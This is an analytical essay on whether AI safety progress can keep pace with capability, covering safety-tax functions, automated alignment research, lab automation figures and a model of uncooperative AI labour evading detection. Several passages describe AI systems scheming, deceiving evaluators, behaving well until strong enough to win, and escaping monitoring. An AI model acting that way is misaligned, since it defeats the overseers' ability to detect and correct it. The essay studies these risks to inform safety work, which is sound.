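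The two-finish-line model compares the frontier with the safety range at only one capability level. Suppose a developer's frontier is at 160 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and rises by 14 points a year. Its safety range ends at 175 and rises by 10 points a year, and AI becomes capable of existential catastrophe at 185. (Only the 14 points a year is a measurement.) The range reaches 185 after one year and the frontier reaches it after about 21 months, so safety wins the race by nine months. But the frontier keeps gaining four points a year on the range and passes it at 212.5 points, after three years and nine months, so the developer leaves the safe range about two years after its frontier reached 185.

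Carlsmith identifies three factors that can prevent this. Safety progress extends the range and makes safe development easier. Risk evaluation estimates where the range ends and where the next step would take the frontier. Capability restraint keeps the developer from taking a step outside the range. Carlsmith compares AI development to an expedition into a dark cave where touching patches of slime releases poison gas. The explorers have a heat lamp that safely melts the slime, a weak flashlight for finding it, and the ability to stand still until the way is clear. A better lamp doesn't help much if they can't see the slime or won't stop walking.

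Better risk evaluation lets a developer advance further without taking more risk. This benefit is easy to underestimate because evaluation makes no AI system safer by itself. If a developer's estimate of its safety range has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 index points, advancing right up to the estimated limit carries a 50 percent chance of passing the true one. To cut that chance to 10 percent, the developer must stop 12.8 points short, which means giving up 11 months of progress at the current pace. If better tests halve the error, a margin of 6.4 points gives the same protection, and the developer can advance five and a half months further.

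Restraint also makes it possible to survive losing the race. In the two-finish-line model, everything is lost if dangerous capability becomes available before alignment does. In Carlsmith's model, a developer that could build a dangerous system may instead wait for its safety range to extend. A civilisation that never builds superintelligence also avoids the catastrophe but gives up some of the main benefits, an outcome Carlsmith calls "costly non-failure."

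With several developers, each has its own frontier and range, and a careful one can't make up for a reckless one. If five developers each had an independent 90 percent chance of staying within their ranges, the chance that all five would do so would be 59 percent. In reality their chances are linked. Published safety research extends everyone's range, shared tests improve everyone's risk evaluation, and rules can restrain all of them. Racing, however, tends to make each developer accept less safety at any given capability level.

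Carlsmith leaves open where the range ends today. That depends partly on technical facts that nobody controls, such as which kinds of training produce models that scheme against their developers. Someone who thinks AI is safe by default might set no upper limit. The model therefore helps identify what people disagree about when they argue over whether capability is outrunning safety, but it can't settle the question.

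### Safety tax functions

Extending the range takes money and time, and the amount needed may change as AI gets more capable. Some people talk about solving the alignment problem, as if spending could stop once it is solved. Others talk about a safety tax, as if developers would have to spend a share of their resources on safety forever. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) combines these views by asking how much safety, S, a dangerous technology needs at each level of capability, C.

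Cotton-Barratt suggests measuring both safety and capability by cumulative investment, in units such as dollars or researcher-months. The safety tax at a given capability level is then S/C, the required safety investment divided by the capability investment. This differs from Young's tax, which was the capability that a particular model loses in safety training. OpenAI's ratio of safety to capability had no target, and S/C provides one, at least for investments. Cumulative investment also gives S and C a common unit, but an imperfect one, because it mixes one-off investment in research with repeated investment in applying it, and the curve depends on how much developers do of each.

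Some problems have a lasting solution. Engineers can apply error-correcting codes to any noisy signal, and fire-resistant materials work in buildings much larger than their inventors had in mind. For such problems, S rises to some amount K and stays there, so the tax K/C shrinks as the technology grows. Other problems, like computer security, keep producing new difficulties as the technology advances, so S keeps rising. Most real problems are a mixture of the two. Error-correcting codes always lose a little efficiency, and individual security holes often have clean fixes. A simple function for a mixed problem is S = K + kC, where K is the cost of the solution and k is the permanent cost per dollar of capability. The tax is then K/C + k, which falls towards k as C grows.

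The table gives an invented example of each, in which the danger is slight when capability spending totals $10 billion and serious by $100 billion. Each cell shows the total safety spending required by that point, with the tax in brackets.

| Total capability spending | Solved once | Ongoing | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.1 billion (1%) | $1 billion (10%) | $0.3 billion (3%) |
| $100 billion | $50 billion (50%) | $10 billion (10%) | $52 billion (52%) |
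| $1 trillion | $50 billion (5%) | $100 billion (10%) | $70 billion (7%) |
| $10 trillion | $50 billion (0.5%) | $1 trillion (10%) | $250 billion (2.5%) |

By the last row, the ongoing problem has cost twenty times as much as the one with a lasting solution, but it is easier to keep up with. The problem with a lasting solution costs less in total but can still be deadly because most of the spending is needed early. If developers always spent 10 percent as much on safety as on capability, they would fully cover the ongoing problem. But they would have spent only $10 billion when the other problem required $50 billion, and they wouldn't catch up until capability spending reached $500 billion.

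Cotton-Barratt plots these functions on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, so that periods with very different levels of investment fit on one page. A constant tax t means S = tC, and therefore

log S = log C + log t.

On the graph this is a 45-degree line, and a higher tax moves it up without changing its slope. The tax that developers need rises where the curve for S is steeper than 45 degrees and falls where it is shallower. The highest of these diagonal lines that the curve touches gives the peak tax. A final version of the graph puts the tax on the vertical axis, which makes the diagonals horizontal and the peak easy to see.

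Four features of the curve determine how hard it is for developers to coordinate on spending enough on safety. Cotton-Barratt guesses that the peak's height matters most. A tax that never exceeds 0.1 percent should be fairly easy to agree on, while one that requires a thousand dollars of safety spending for every dollar spent on capability would take extraordinary cooperation.

How suddenly the tax rises also matters. Suppose it climbs from 10 percent to a peak of 50 percent at $100 billion of capability spending, and developers have spent only what they needed to on safety so far. If the climb starts at $50 billion, they need $45 billion of safety spending to go with the next $50 billion of capability spending, or 47 percent of new spending. If it starts at $90 billion, they need $41 billion to go with the next $10 billion, or 80 percent. The peak is the same in both cases, but in the second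 almost everyone has to switch to safety work for a while. A single large jump in capability would have the same effect.

The other two features are how long the peak lasts and how high the tax is in the end. Governments and companies may be more willing to make a big effort once than to keep it up for decades, and competition has more time to reduce a permanent tax than a temporary one.

There is a general argument for expecting the curve to peak. A technology too weak to do harm needs little safety, so the curve starts low. Once the technology is mature and nothing important is left to discover about it, developers only have to apply the best methods. In between, they also have to find those methods. A peak is plausible but not inevitable, and Cotton-Barratt allows for several peaks, or for none above the final level if safety research finishes before efficiency research.

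*AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) places the peak in the safety tax at mildly to moderately superintelligent systems. Systems about as good as humans at research and planning would struggle to take over, because they would have to build an independent power base or hide inside a company that is looking for them. By the time strongly superintelligent systems arrive, people and earlier AI systems will probably have worked out most of the general theory of supervising smarter minds. The middle period is also when automated research is most likely to speed up capability far more than safety, which would raise the tax further. Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident about any of this. If it is right, a developer's success in meeting today's safety requirements is little evidence that it can meet those at the peak.

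The safety tax at a given capability level need not be the same for every task. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (Gooen, 2026) suggests reserving expensive, very safe AI agents for the fewer than 1 percent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If a safe agent costs twenty times as much as an ordinary one and handles 1 percent of equally sized tasks, the total cost rises by 19 percent. Using it for every task would raise the cost by 1,900 percent. The saving depends on recognising the dangerous tasks in advance. This approach also doesn't protect against an ordinary agent that misbehaves on a task that looked harmless.

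### Contours for different risk tolerances

More safety spending usually just makes a catastrophe less likely, whereas S has so far been a sharp boundary between safe and unsafe. Cotton-Barratt therefore replaces the single curve with contours like those on a map, each showing the tax needed to keep risk at a given level. One can choose an acceptable risk and find the tax it requires, or start with the tax developers will realistically accept and find the resulting risk.

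The distance between contours depends largely on how well people understand the problem. The next table compares two problems at a single capability level. In both, the best guess is that a 10 percent tax is enough. For the familiar problem the true requirement could easily be a quarter higher or lower, and for the unfamiliar one it could easily be ten times higher or lower. (More exactly, the logarithm of the requirement is normally distributed, and one standard deviation is a factor of 1.26 in the first case and 10 in the second.)

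| Desired chance that safety spending is enough | Tax for the familiar problem | Tax for the unfamiliar problem |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 13% | 191% |
| 99% | 17% | 2,120% |

A little extra safety spending makes success nearly certain on the familiar problem. On the unfamiliar one, 99 percent confidence requires spending $21 on safety for every dollar spent on capability, and doubling the tax from 10 to 20 percent only raises the chance of success from 50 to 62 percent. AI safety may well resemble the unfamiliar problem. If it does, people who want a modest tax and people who want an enormous one could agree about how hard alignment probably is and differ only in how much risk they tolerate.

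The contours can move closer together as researchers learn how hard the problem is. Research on this question can save far more money than it costs, even if it doesn't make any system safer. But Cotton-Barratt warns that the contours may stay far apart if developers can't tell, even after making the investment, whether they have dealt with the problem.

### Objections to a required level

One objection is that AI does not become dangerous at any particular capability level. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks, including takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each follow instructions. They argue that these could occur at different stages of development, some long after the first AGI. Another of their risks, a preventive war to stop a rival from getting AGI, depends on what governments believe about AI and could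 break out before anyone has built a dangerous system. Alignment research therefore cannot bring that risk within a developer's safety range.

This is a serious problem for the two-finish-line model, which has only one date for danger. It is less serious for Carlsmith's model, which is mainly about losing control of AI but also extends to other risks that grow with capability. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), Carlsmith advised against picturing restraint as a single pause in which researchers solve alignment. He argued that safety standards should apply again at each new level of capability, and that developers should have a real way to meet them and move on.

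In practice, such standards come in steps, and each step has to cover a range of capability. *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* makes this point about an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, which required the security measures for one level to suffice until models reached the next. Greenblatt worried that stronger measures might not be required until AI had made AI research about five times as fast, and that slow measurement could delay them further. If the required safety doubles with every 10 index points and the steps are 20 points apart, a standard that is just sufficient at the bottom of a step provides a quarter of what is needed at the top. If developers notice six months late that they have reached the next step, they will have gained another seven points, and the old standard will provide 15 percent of what is needed.

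Setting a safety requirement for each capability level also assumes that equally capable systems are about equally dangerous. *The Checklist*, an essay on what AI safety work has to achieve, acknowledges that its stages assume risk and capability "track each other in a relatively predictable way." In Anthropic's sandbox tests, models with similar capability scores misbehaved at very different rates, which gives some reason to doubt this assumption. The amount of safety a system needs evidently depends on how its developer trained it as well as on how capable it is.

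A second objection is that safety is not one quantity. Cotton-Barratt concedes this for both S and C, and adds that a change in how people build AI could make earlier safety investments much less useful. A single total for safety progress also hides whether developers need every solution or only one. Suppose the toy case has two separate safety solutions, such as one for training honest models and one for containing dishonest ones, and each arrives independently in 8 years on average with a standard deviation of 4. The chance of having sufficient safety before dangerous capability arrives falls from 0.25 to 0.08 if developers need both solutions, and rises to 0.42 if either is enough.

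Carlsmith answers that the model extends naturally to many dimensions, where the aim is to stay out of unsafe regions. With one dimension, developers can only advance or stop, but with several they can also steer, for example towards narrow systems that don't pursue goals of their own. Carlsmith doubts that such systems would deliver as many of the benefits as their advocates hope. The extra dimensions also make the model harder to use, because a single frontier and a single range no longer describe a developer's position.

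People may find out the required level of safety only after they have failed to reach it, and this objection seems the hardest to answer. leogao explains why safety is harder to check than capability. Anyone can check that a system is superintelligent by asking it to make a trillion dollars, and even faking success would take great ability. To check that it is aligned, people have to tell honest behaviour from skilful deception, which gets harder as the system gets smarter. A developer far outside its safety range could therefore get the same test results as one well inside it.

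Some people in these forum debates reply that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge collapses. This works as long as early failures are small and resemble the later, larger ones. It would fail if systems behaved well until they were strong enough to win. leogao suggests demanding something stronger than alignment that is easier to verify, and devoting more resources to achieving it. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, developers would accept a higher tax in exchange for knowing that it was enough. leogao thinks it plausible that such standards exist, but expects the ones that would guarantee alignment to be extremely hard to make progress on.

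## What happens when AI does the research on both sides

A safety requirement is only useful if researchers can meet it before the systems it covers arrive. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many safety experts fear this, because alignment may not speed up as much as capability. But AI systems can do safety research too, so automation doesn't have to favour capability.

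### Why the speed of takeoff can cancel out

Let L be the research labour available at a given moment, counting people and AI systems together. Suppose capability C grows at the rate aL and safety S at the rate bL. The constants a and b reflect both the share of labour each side gets and how productive that labour is. The safety gained per unit of capability is then

dS/dC = bL/(aL) = b/a.

L has dropped out, so if b/a is one half, a 100-point rise in capability comes with 50 points of safety, whether it takes ten years or ten weeks. This remains true in the feedback loop people usually worry about, where more capable AI supplies more labour and L explodes, because the extra labour speeds up both sides by the same factor.

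On these assumptions, a fast takeoff is no worse for safety than a slow one, and slowing both sides equally would only add state hazard. To improve safety, developers would have to raise b/a, either by moving labour from capability to safety or by slowing capability research alone.

### When safety research has to wait

The cancellation fails if extra labour stops helping one side. If part of safety research is serial, as Soares argues, safety can grow no faster than some maximum rate m, however much labour is available. Once L exceeds m/b, the safety gained per unit of capability is

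dS/dC = m/(aL),

which shrinks as labour grows. In the table, today's labour counts as 1, a is 10 points a year, b is 5 and m is 20.

| Research labour | Time for 100 points of capability | Safety gained without a limit | Safety gained with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 2.5 years | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 1 year | 50 | 20 |
| 40 | 3 months | 50 | 5 |

Beyond the limit, the safety gained is m multiplied by the time that passes. Slowing both sides to half speed doubles the safety gained, provided the limit still applies, while putting more AI systems to work on safety adds nothing. Without the limit, the slowdown adds nothing and the extra AI systems add safety. Two people could therefore agree on how fast takeoff will be and how good AI is at research, yet disagree completely about a slowdown because they disagree about m.

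The limit depends on what safety researchers are waiting for. If the slow part is thinking, faster AI raises m. Systems that think 40 times as fast as people could get through 25 years of consecutive thought in seven and a half months. Faster thinking doesn't help much if researchers are waiting for a model to finish training, a rare failure to appear, or people to check the results.

Capability research has to wait for things as well. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic once its model Claude was writing more of the code. Anthropic considers this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that nobody speeds up come to determine its pace. If a fraction f of the work can't go any faster and the rest goes L times as fast, the overall speed-up is

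1 / (f + (1 − f)/L).

Suppose f, the share of research time spent on waiting that extra labour cannot shorten, is 20 percent for safety and 5 percent for capability. Tenfold labour then speeds up safety 3.6 times and capability 6.9 times, so safety gained per unit of capability falls to about half its old value. With unlimited labour, the speed-ups are 5 and 20 times, and the ratio falls to a quarter of its old value. If the two shares were swapped, unlimited labour would raise the ratio fourfold. A fast takeoff is therefore worse for safety only if waiting takes up a larger share of safety research than of capability research.

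One plausible reason to expect this is that capability researchers can test their ideas on the systems they already have, while alignment researchers often want to know how a future system will behave. Some people in forum debates reply that this difference should shrink once strong AI systems are available to study. They add that capability research will increasingly involve long-running tasks, whereas research on the inner workings of models often won't.

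Developers could also delay capability progress until safety catches up. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects general AI progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring." If developers stopped whenever they lost that confidence, the limit on safety research would also limit capability, and extra labour would no longer widen the gap. But this depends on what developers and governments choose to do, because nothing in the research process forces them to stop.

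### How much labour each step needs

The constants a and b will probably change as AI improves. In forum discussions of this problem, people therefore ask more specifically how much labour it takes to advance capability from one level to the next, and how much it takes to make systems at the next level safe.

If a fraction s of labour goes to safety, safety keeps up as long as

(labour for the safety step) / (labour for the capability step) ≤ s/(1 − s).

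With 5 percent of labour on safety, the right-hand side is 5/95, so a safety step can take at most one nineteenth as much labour as the matching capability step. The total amount of labour cancels again. If capability steps need ten times as much labour, safety research also gets ten times as much labour per capability step, which is one reason to find a slow takeoff reassuring.

A slow takeoff may be less reassuring than it looks, because the difficulty of capability research is probably correlated with the difficulty of safety research. If capability progress is hard because small experiments reveal little about large systems, safety progress may be hard for the same reason. Safety researchers would then have more labour available in a slow takeoff, but also more work to do. By the same argument, a fast takeoff would be some evidence that safety research also responds well to extra labour.

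One rough forum estimate gives the chance that safety keeps up after people hand safety research over to AI. It assumes that safety will be fine if more than 100,000 of these systems, working in parallel, can do the equivalent of 20 consecutive years of research before much more capable systems arrive. At 40 times human speed, that takes six months, and the estimate gives a 65 percent chance that the stronger systems arrive sooner. However, systems of intermediate capability would also work on safety. If their labour is worth three times as much in the second third of the period and ten times as much in the last third, the 20 years of research take less than six weeks. The final estimate is roughly an 80 percent chance that safety keeps up.

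This relies on two large assumptions. The first is that the AI systems doing the research are already aligned, which the estimate treats as a separate hard problem. The second is that the research is mostly thinking. If it includes two years of experiments that nobody can speed up, neither six months nor six weeks is enough.

If the safety tax peaks partway through, as Cotton-Barratt expected in *AI safety tax dynamics* (23 October 2024), safety will need more labour at some stages than at others. Suppose capability passes through three stages that each take 95 units of labour, while the safety work takes 2, 30 and 4 units. A developer that spends 5 percent of its labour on safety does 5 units of safety work per stage. Its safety work is 3 units ahead at the end of the first stage, 22 behind at the end of the second and 21 behind at the end of the third. The danger comes from the second stage,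 where b/a is low. Ten times as much labour on both sides would bring that stage forward and get the developer through all three stages ten times as fast, but with the same shortfalls. To finish the second stage's safety work on time, the developer would have to raise safety's share of labour to 22 percent during that stage.

### Models that help align their successors

The most common hope for automated safety research is that each aligned model will help align the next one. leogao compared this process to a proof by induction to explain how it could fail, but didn't say how likely any one step is to fail. That likelihood depends on how much stronger each model is than the one before.

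Optimists in the forum debates point out that a new model is weaker than its predecessor for most of its training, so the older model can help instil good values early and then only has to maintain them. Sceptics reply that capability grows exponentially, so each new model would be further ahead of the last and the older model's job would keep getting harder.

Whether the steps are growing depends on whether one measures time horizons in hours or in doublings. The optimists prefer doublings because each one would give the newer model the same relative advantage over the older one. Suppose the older model succeeds on half of all two-hour tasks, and the newer one on half of all four-hour tasks. If someone splits a four-hour task into two independent two-hour pieces, the older model completes both a quarter of the time, which is half the newer model's success rate.

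The weak point is that the work of supervising a smarter system may not divide into easier tasks. An older model that can check every line of a proposed training method might still miss a flaw in the method as a whole. The Epoch index's linear rise doesn't resolve this, because nobody has shown that a 10-point gap is equally hard to supervise at 150 and at 250.

Developers can partly control the size of the steps. At 14 index points a year, a new model every six months means steps of 7 points. If automation raised the pace fivefold, the same schedule would mean steps of 35 points. A developer could keep to 7 points by training a new model every five weeks, but only if it could align and test each one in that time. If alignment and testing took two months, the steps would be at least 12 points unless the developer held capability back. A chain of models can therefore reach the limit m even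 if every model in it is good at alignment research.

### Automated alignment research

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the best evidence so far that AI can do useful safety research. The team built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known alignment failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The agents could see and build on one another's results.

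The main score was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model starts at 0.6 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect, raising it to 0.7 achieves a quarter. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks for each failure using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. They also rejected methods that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and they didn't let the agents train on answers from a stronger model.

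The agents made progress on all ten failures. For every failure, their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in most cases reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

For comparison, 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long cost about $128, at about $4 an hour each, excluding the chips they trained on. Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour.

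The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. At least one human idea scored above zero without damaging capability on only four of the seven failures, and on those four the agents took 8.6 hours to overtake the best human idea. A more informative finding is that agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction, in 30 runs of each kind. For this kind of work, at least, a lack of human guidance does not seem to be what limits the agents.

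Another experiment is closer to the chain of successors. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on the Epoch index, create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The result is encouraging, but the two models are only 2 index points apart, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

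In the simple model's terms, these experiments suggest that AI labour can raise safety quickly where good tests exist and results arrive in half an hour. They provide much less evidence about m. The five agents tried 150 methods, about 30 each. If a failure appeared only after three days of operation, 30 consecutive trials would take three months instead of fitting into 48 hours. Chen and colleagues raise this concern themselves, and warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

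Some alignment research has no reliable test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research, automated researchers could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. If a quarter of the apparent safety gains were wrong, the true rate would be 0.75bL. Developers who knew this could do a third more safety research to make up the loss. But if nobody notices the errors, developers will advance as if the whole gain were real. The experiments by Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided this problem by using failures that benchmarks can measure.

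### How much of the research AI already does

The two leading developers published figures on their own automation in September 2026. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates research tasks from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without a human in the loop. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning AI did at least large chunks of it under close direction, but none was at AL5.

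Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate its own work carries risks. A bigger problem for a race model is that the index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If Claude does the 26 percent it leads instantly and the rest takes as long as before, Amdahl's law implies that the work overall gets done 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true speed-up could be higher, because Claude also helps with the remaining work, or lower, because supervising Claude takes time.

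Anthropic also reported that, in one week of July, safety work got about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and about 12 percent of its compute for research driven by AI. By the condition above, a 6 percent share of labour is enough if a safety step takes at most a sixteenth as much labour as a capability step, and a 12 percent share is enough if it takes at most a seventh. The higher share in AI-driven research is mildly good news, since it suggests that automation at Anthropic has not so far favoured capability in the allocation of compute. Anthropic calls both figures conservative and warns that some safety research takes much more human time than compute.

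The meaning of "safety work" is also uncertain. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary describes the same 6 to 12 percent as going to safety monitoring. Monitoring can prevent harm today without producing knowledge that makes the next model safer, so only part of this compute may count towards safety progress.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the amount of labour more directly. It reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, based on how long agents ran. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI's computing power had also grown considerably.

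Kahn describes the 3.1 days as research output, but they measure how long agents ran, and an hour of an agent's time may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's. If an agent-day is worth a tenth of a human day, total labour is 1.31 times what people supply alone, which would speed up progress by 14 percent under the square-root rule. If it is worth a full human day, total labour is 4.1 times what people supply, and progress would speed up by 102 percent. OpenAI gives some reasons to doubt the higher figure. Agents do very little high-level planning, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

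In August, OpenAI limited work on its strongest model class, Astra, after early evidence of dangerous cyber capabilities. It reported that the computing power allocated to Astra fell by 59.2 percent in the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent. That increase offset about 85 percent of the reduction. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. They show that stopping one kind of capability research doesn't automatically reduce L or raise safety's share of it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* goes too far in treating them as a measure of how little a safety restriction achieves, because the restriction was meant to contain one model, and OpenAI doesn't say how much of the redirected compute went to safety research.

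None of these studies compares the speed-up in safety research with the speed-up in capability research. Chen and colleagues measured automated safety research but did not give the same agents a matching capability task. Anthropic counted compute for safety and capability separately, but the published index gives one figure for both. OpenAI's figures also cover its whole research organisation, and the company says it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace."

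The missing quantity is the change in b/a. If automation multiplies capability progress by 1.88, Anthropic's central estimate for Mythos 5.2, it must also multiply safety progress by 1.88 to keep the ratio constant. A developer could begin to test this by publishing its automation index separately for safety and capability teams. A better test would withhold AI agents from randomly chosen safety and capability projects and compare how much longer each kind takes. This would measure speed on both sides, but not how much the finished projects contribute to safety or capability.

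### EleutherAI's model of governability

The simple model assumes that all AI labour is willing to do whatever research people assign to it. EleutherAI's governability model drops this assumption by splitting the AI labour that builds future systems into cooperative and uncooperative shares. Work is uncooperative if a sufficiently good later audit would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to produce successors that are also prone to misbehave. The split is by task, so a single AI system can contribute to both shares.

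Some cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative successors, which EleutherAI calls leakage, and there is no leakage in the other direction. Human and cooperative AI labour build up a stock of detection and repair methods, which catch part of the uncooperative work. A competing stock of ways for misbehaviour to go unnoticed grows through uncooperative labour and as AI systems become more complex. The fraction of misbehaviour that developers observe is the first stock divided by the sum of the two. Developers can suppress only the observed misbehaviour that they have also learned to fix.

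EleutherAI measures time by the growth of automation instead of by the calendar. If A is the amount of AI labour and A₀ its starting level, the clock is

σ = ln(A/A₀),

and it advances by 0.69 each time AI labour doubles. The purpose is to make takeoff speed cancel, much as L did in the simple model. Both kinds of labour grow at a common pace multiplied by their shares of new production, so dividing by the growth of total labour removes the common pace. A fast and a slow takeoff then follow the same path and differ only in how many months they take.

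With EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share starts at 5 percent and settles near 25 percent. The balance at that point is easiest to see with 100 units of AI labour, 75 of them cooperative:

- Leakage of 6.2 percent from the cooperative labour produces 4.7 uncooperative units.
- The 25 uncooperative units reproduce themselves, for a total of 29.7.
- Detection and repair catches about 19 percent of these, or 5.6 units, and leaves 24.
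- Of the 5.6 units caught, 70 percent are lost (for example, because a filter discards the work), and the rest become cooperative. Total production is therefore 96 units.

When the uncooperative share is 25 percent, its share of new production is 24/96, also 25 percent, so it stops changing. At 10 percent, EleutherAI's line for high risk, the same calculation gives about 12 percent, so the share keeps rising. If AI labour keeps doubling every five months, the share crosses that line when AI labour is about ten times human labour, roughly 1.4 years after the two are equal. At the 25 percent level, developers would observe only about a third of the misbehaviour, so their audits would show a rate of around 8 percent.

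Several changes would bring the long-run share below 10 percent:

| Single change to the central estimates | Size needed |
|---|---|
| Less leakage from AI labour | About half |
| Uncooperative labour reproduces less effectively | About 30% less |
| More monitoring | About 3 times |
| Faster repair of known problems | About 6 times |

Monitoring helps more than repair because developers can't fix what they haven't observed. Even extremely fast repair would only lower the uncooperative share to about 8 percent. Starting with a smaller uncooperative share doesn't change its long-run level, because leakage and reproduction bring it back up. If repair is even slightly slower than the central estimate, the uncooperative share takes over completely.

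EleutherAI's conclusion that safety investment should roughly triple assumes that three times the money buys three times the monitoring. Under the square-root rule, it would take nine times the money. EleutherAI uses a square root when it applies the model to *AI 2027*, a rapid-takeoff scenario for which it sets leakage at 90 percent. The developer in the scenario slows AI progress about tenfold and, on EleutherAI's reading, increases safety effort tenfold. Together these changes raise detection and repair per unit of AI progress by 10 × √10, or about 32 times. In the model, an increase of about 30 times is enough to hold the uncooperative share just above 10 percent. The close agreement is partly luck, since EleutherAI had to infer most of these numbers from a story, but the example shows that a slowdown can help even when takeoff speed cancels out, because capability slows down while safety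 research speeds up.

The result of 25 percent is very uncertain. When EleutherAI varied seven of the estimates at random, 35 percent of the simulated futures stayed below the 10 percent line. EleutherAI started its estimates from current misbehaviour and assumed that all of it can reproduce itself, which it says is not true today. If only a tenth could, the long-run share would be about 1.5 percent. But EleutherAI also found that large swings in how well uncooperative labour spreads would reduce the proportion of futures below the 10 percent line from 35 to as little as 20 percent.

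EleutherAI lists further weaknesses. The model assumes that the rates of leakage, reproduction and repair stay constant, however capable AI becomes, and that repair never falls on cooperative work by mistake. It also assumes that developers don't respond to bad news by moving resources to safety, and that a large uncooperative share doesn't start to attack the cooperative one. For these reasons EleutherAI considers the model less informative above 10 percent. The central result, 25 percent, is above that level, so it is better understood as a sign that the share would leave the safe region than as a forecast of where it would stop.

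One of the constant rates, the repair rate, also leaves out the serial time that repair may need. EleutherAI estimated it from Anthropic's audits, in which known kinds of misbehaviour halved about every four months. It divided the doubling time of AI labour, about five months, by this halving time to get 1.27 (using unrounded figures). Keeping this ratio fixed assumes that repair speeds up whenever automation does. If retraining and testing kept the halving time at four months, the ratio would fall as takeoff sped up. EleutherAI's own range for the doubling time is three to seven months. With repair fixed at four months, its equations would put the long-run uncooperative share at about 19 percent for a seven-month doubling time, while uncooperative labour would eventually take over if the doubling time were three months.

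## When waiting for more safety research pays

If part of safety research takes calendar time that no amount of AI labour can shorten, the only way to get more of it done before a dangerous launch is to launch later. But during the wait, people go on dying and other threats to humanity remain. In models that weigh these harms against the gain in safety, the best time to launch superintelligence ranges from today to well over a century from now. Most of the difference comes from two inputs: how fast research lowers the risk of a launch, and whose survival counts.

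### The timing rule

A minimal model that appeared on a forum in 2021 treats superintelligence as a gamble that humanity takes once, at a date of its choosing. If the system is aligned, humanity achieves its full potential. If it isn't, humanity goes extinct. Until the launch, humanity also runs a background risk of extinction from something else, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which an aligned superintelligence would prevent. Let m be the background hazard rate per year, and let the launch risk P(t) be the probability that a system launched at time t is unaligned. (In the terms of the first section, m is a state hazard and P a step hazard, except that the dangerous state is now the world without superintelligence.)

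Humanity succeeds if it survives until the launch and the launch goes well, which has probability

W(t) = exp(−mt) × (1 − P(t)).

A brief delay dt shrinks the first factor by the fraction m·dt. If safety research is lowering P, the delay also increases the second factor, by the fraction −P′/(1 − P)·dt, where P′ is the rate at which P changes. Waiting therefore pays as long as

−P′/(1 − P) > m,

and the best time to launch is when the two sides are equal. Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent and a year of research would lower it to 19. The chance of a successful launch rises from 80 to 81 percent, a proportional gain of 1.25 percent, so the year is worth waiting if the background risk is below about 1.2 percent.

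The model also puts an upper limit on the wait, however fast research lowers the risk. At best, waiting makes the launch perfectly safe. So if the launch risk is 50 percent today, it can't be worth waiting so long that other dangers have a 50 percent chance of ending humanity first. That limit is 693 years with m = 0.001 and 28 years with m = 0.025. By the same logic, if the background risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, humanity should eventually launch however dangerous the system is, because something else will otherwise destroy humanity.

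To get an actual date, we need a formula for P(t). A convenient simplification is that the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls at a constant rate r, so that P(t) = 0.5 exp(−rt). Then −P′ equals rP, and the two sides of the rule are equal when the launch risk reaches m/(r + m). That happens at

t = ln[0.5(r + m)/m]/r.
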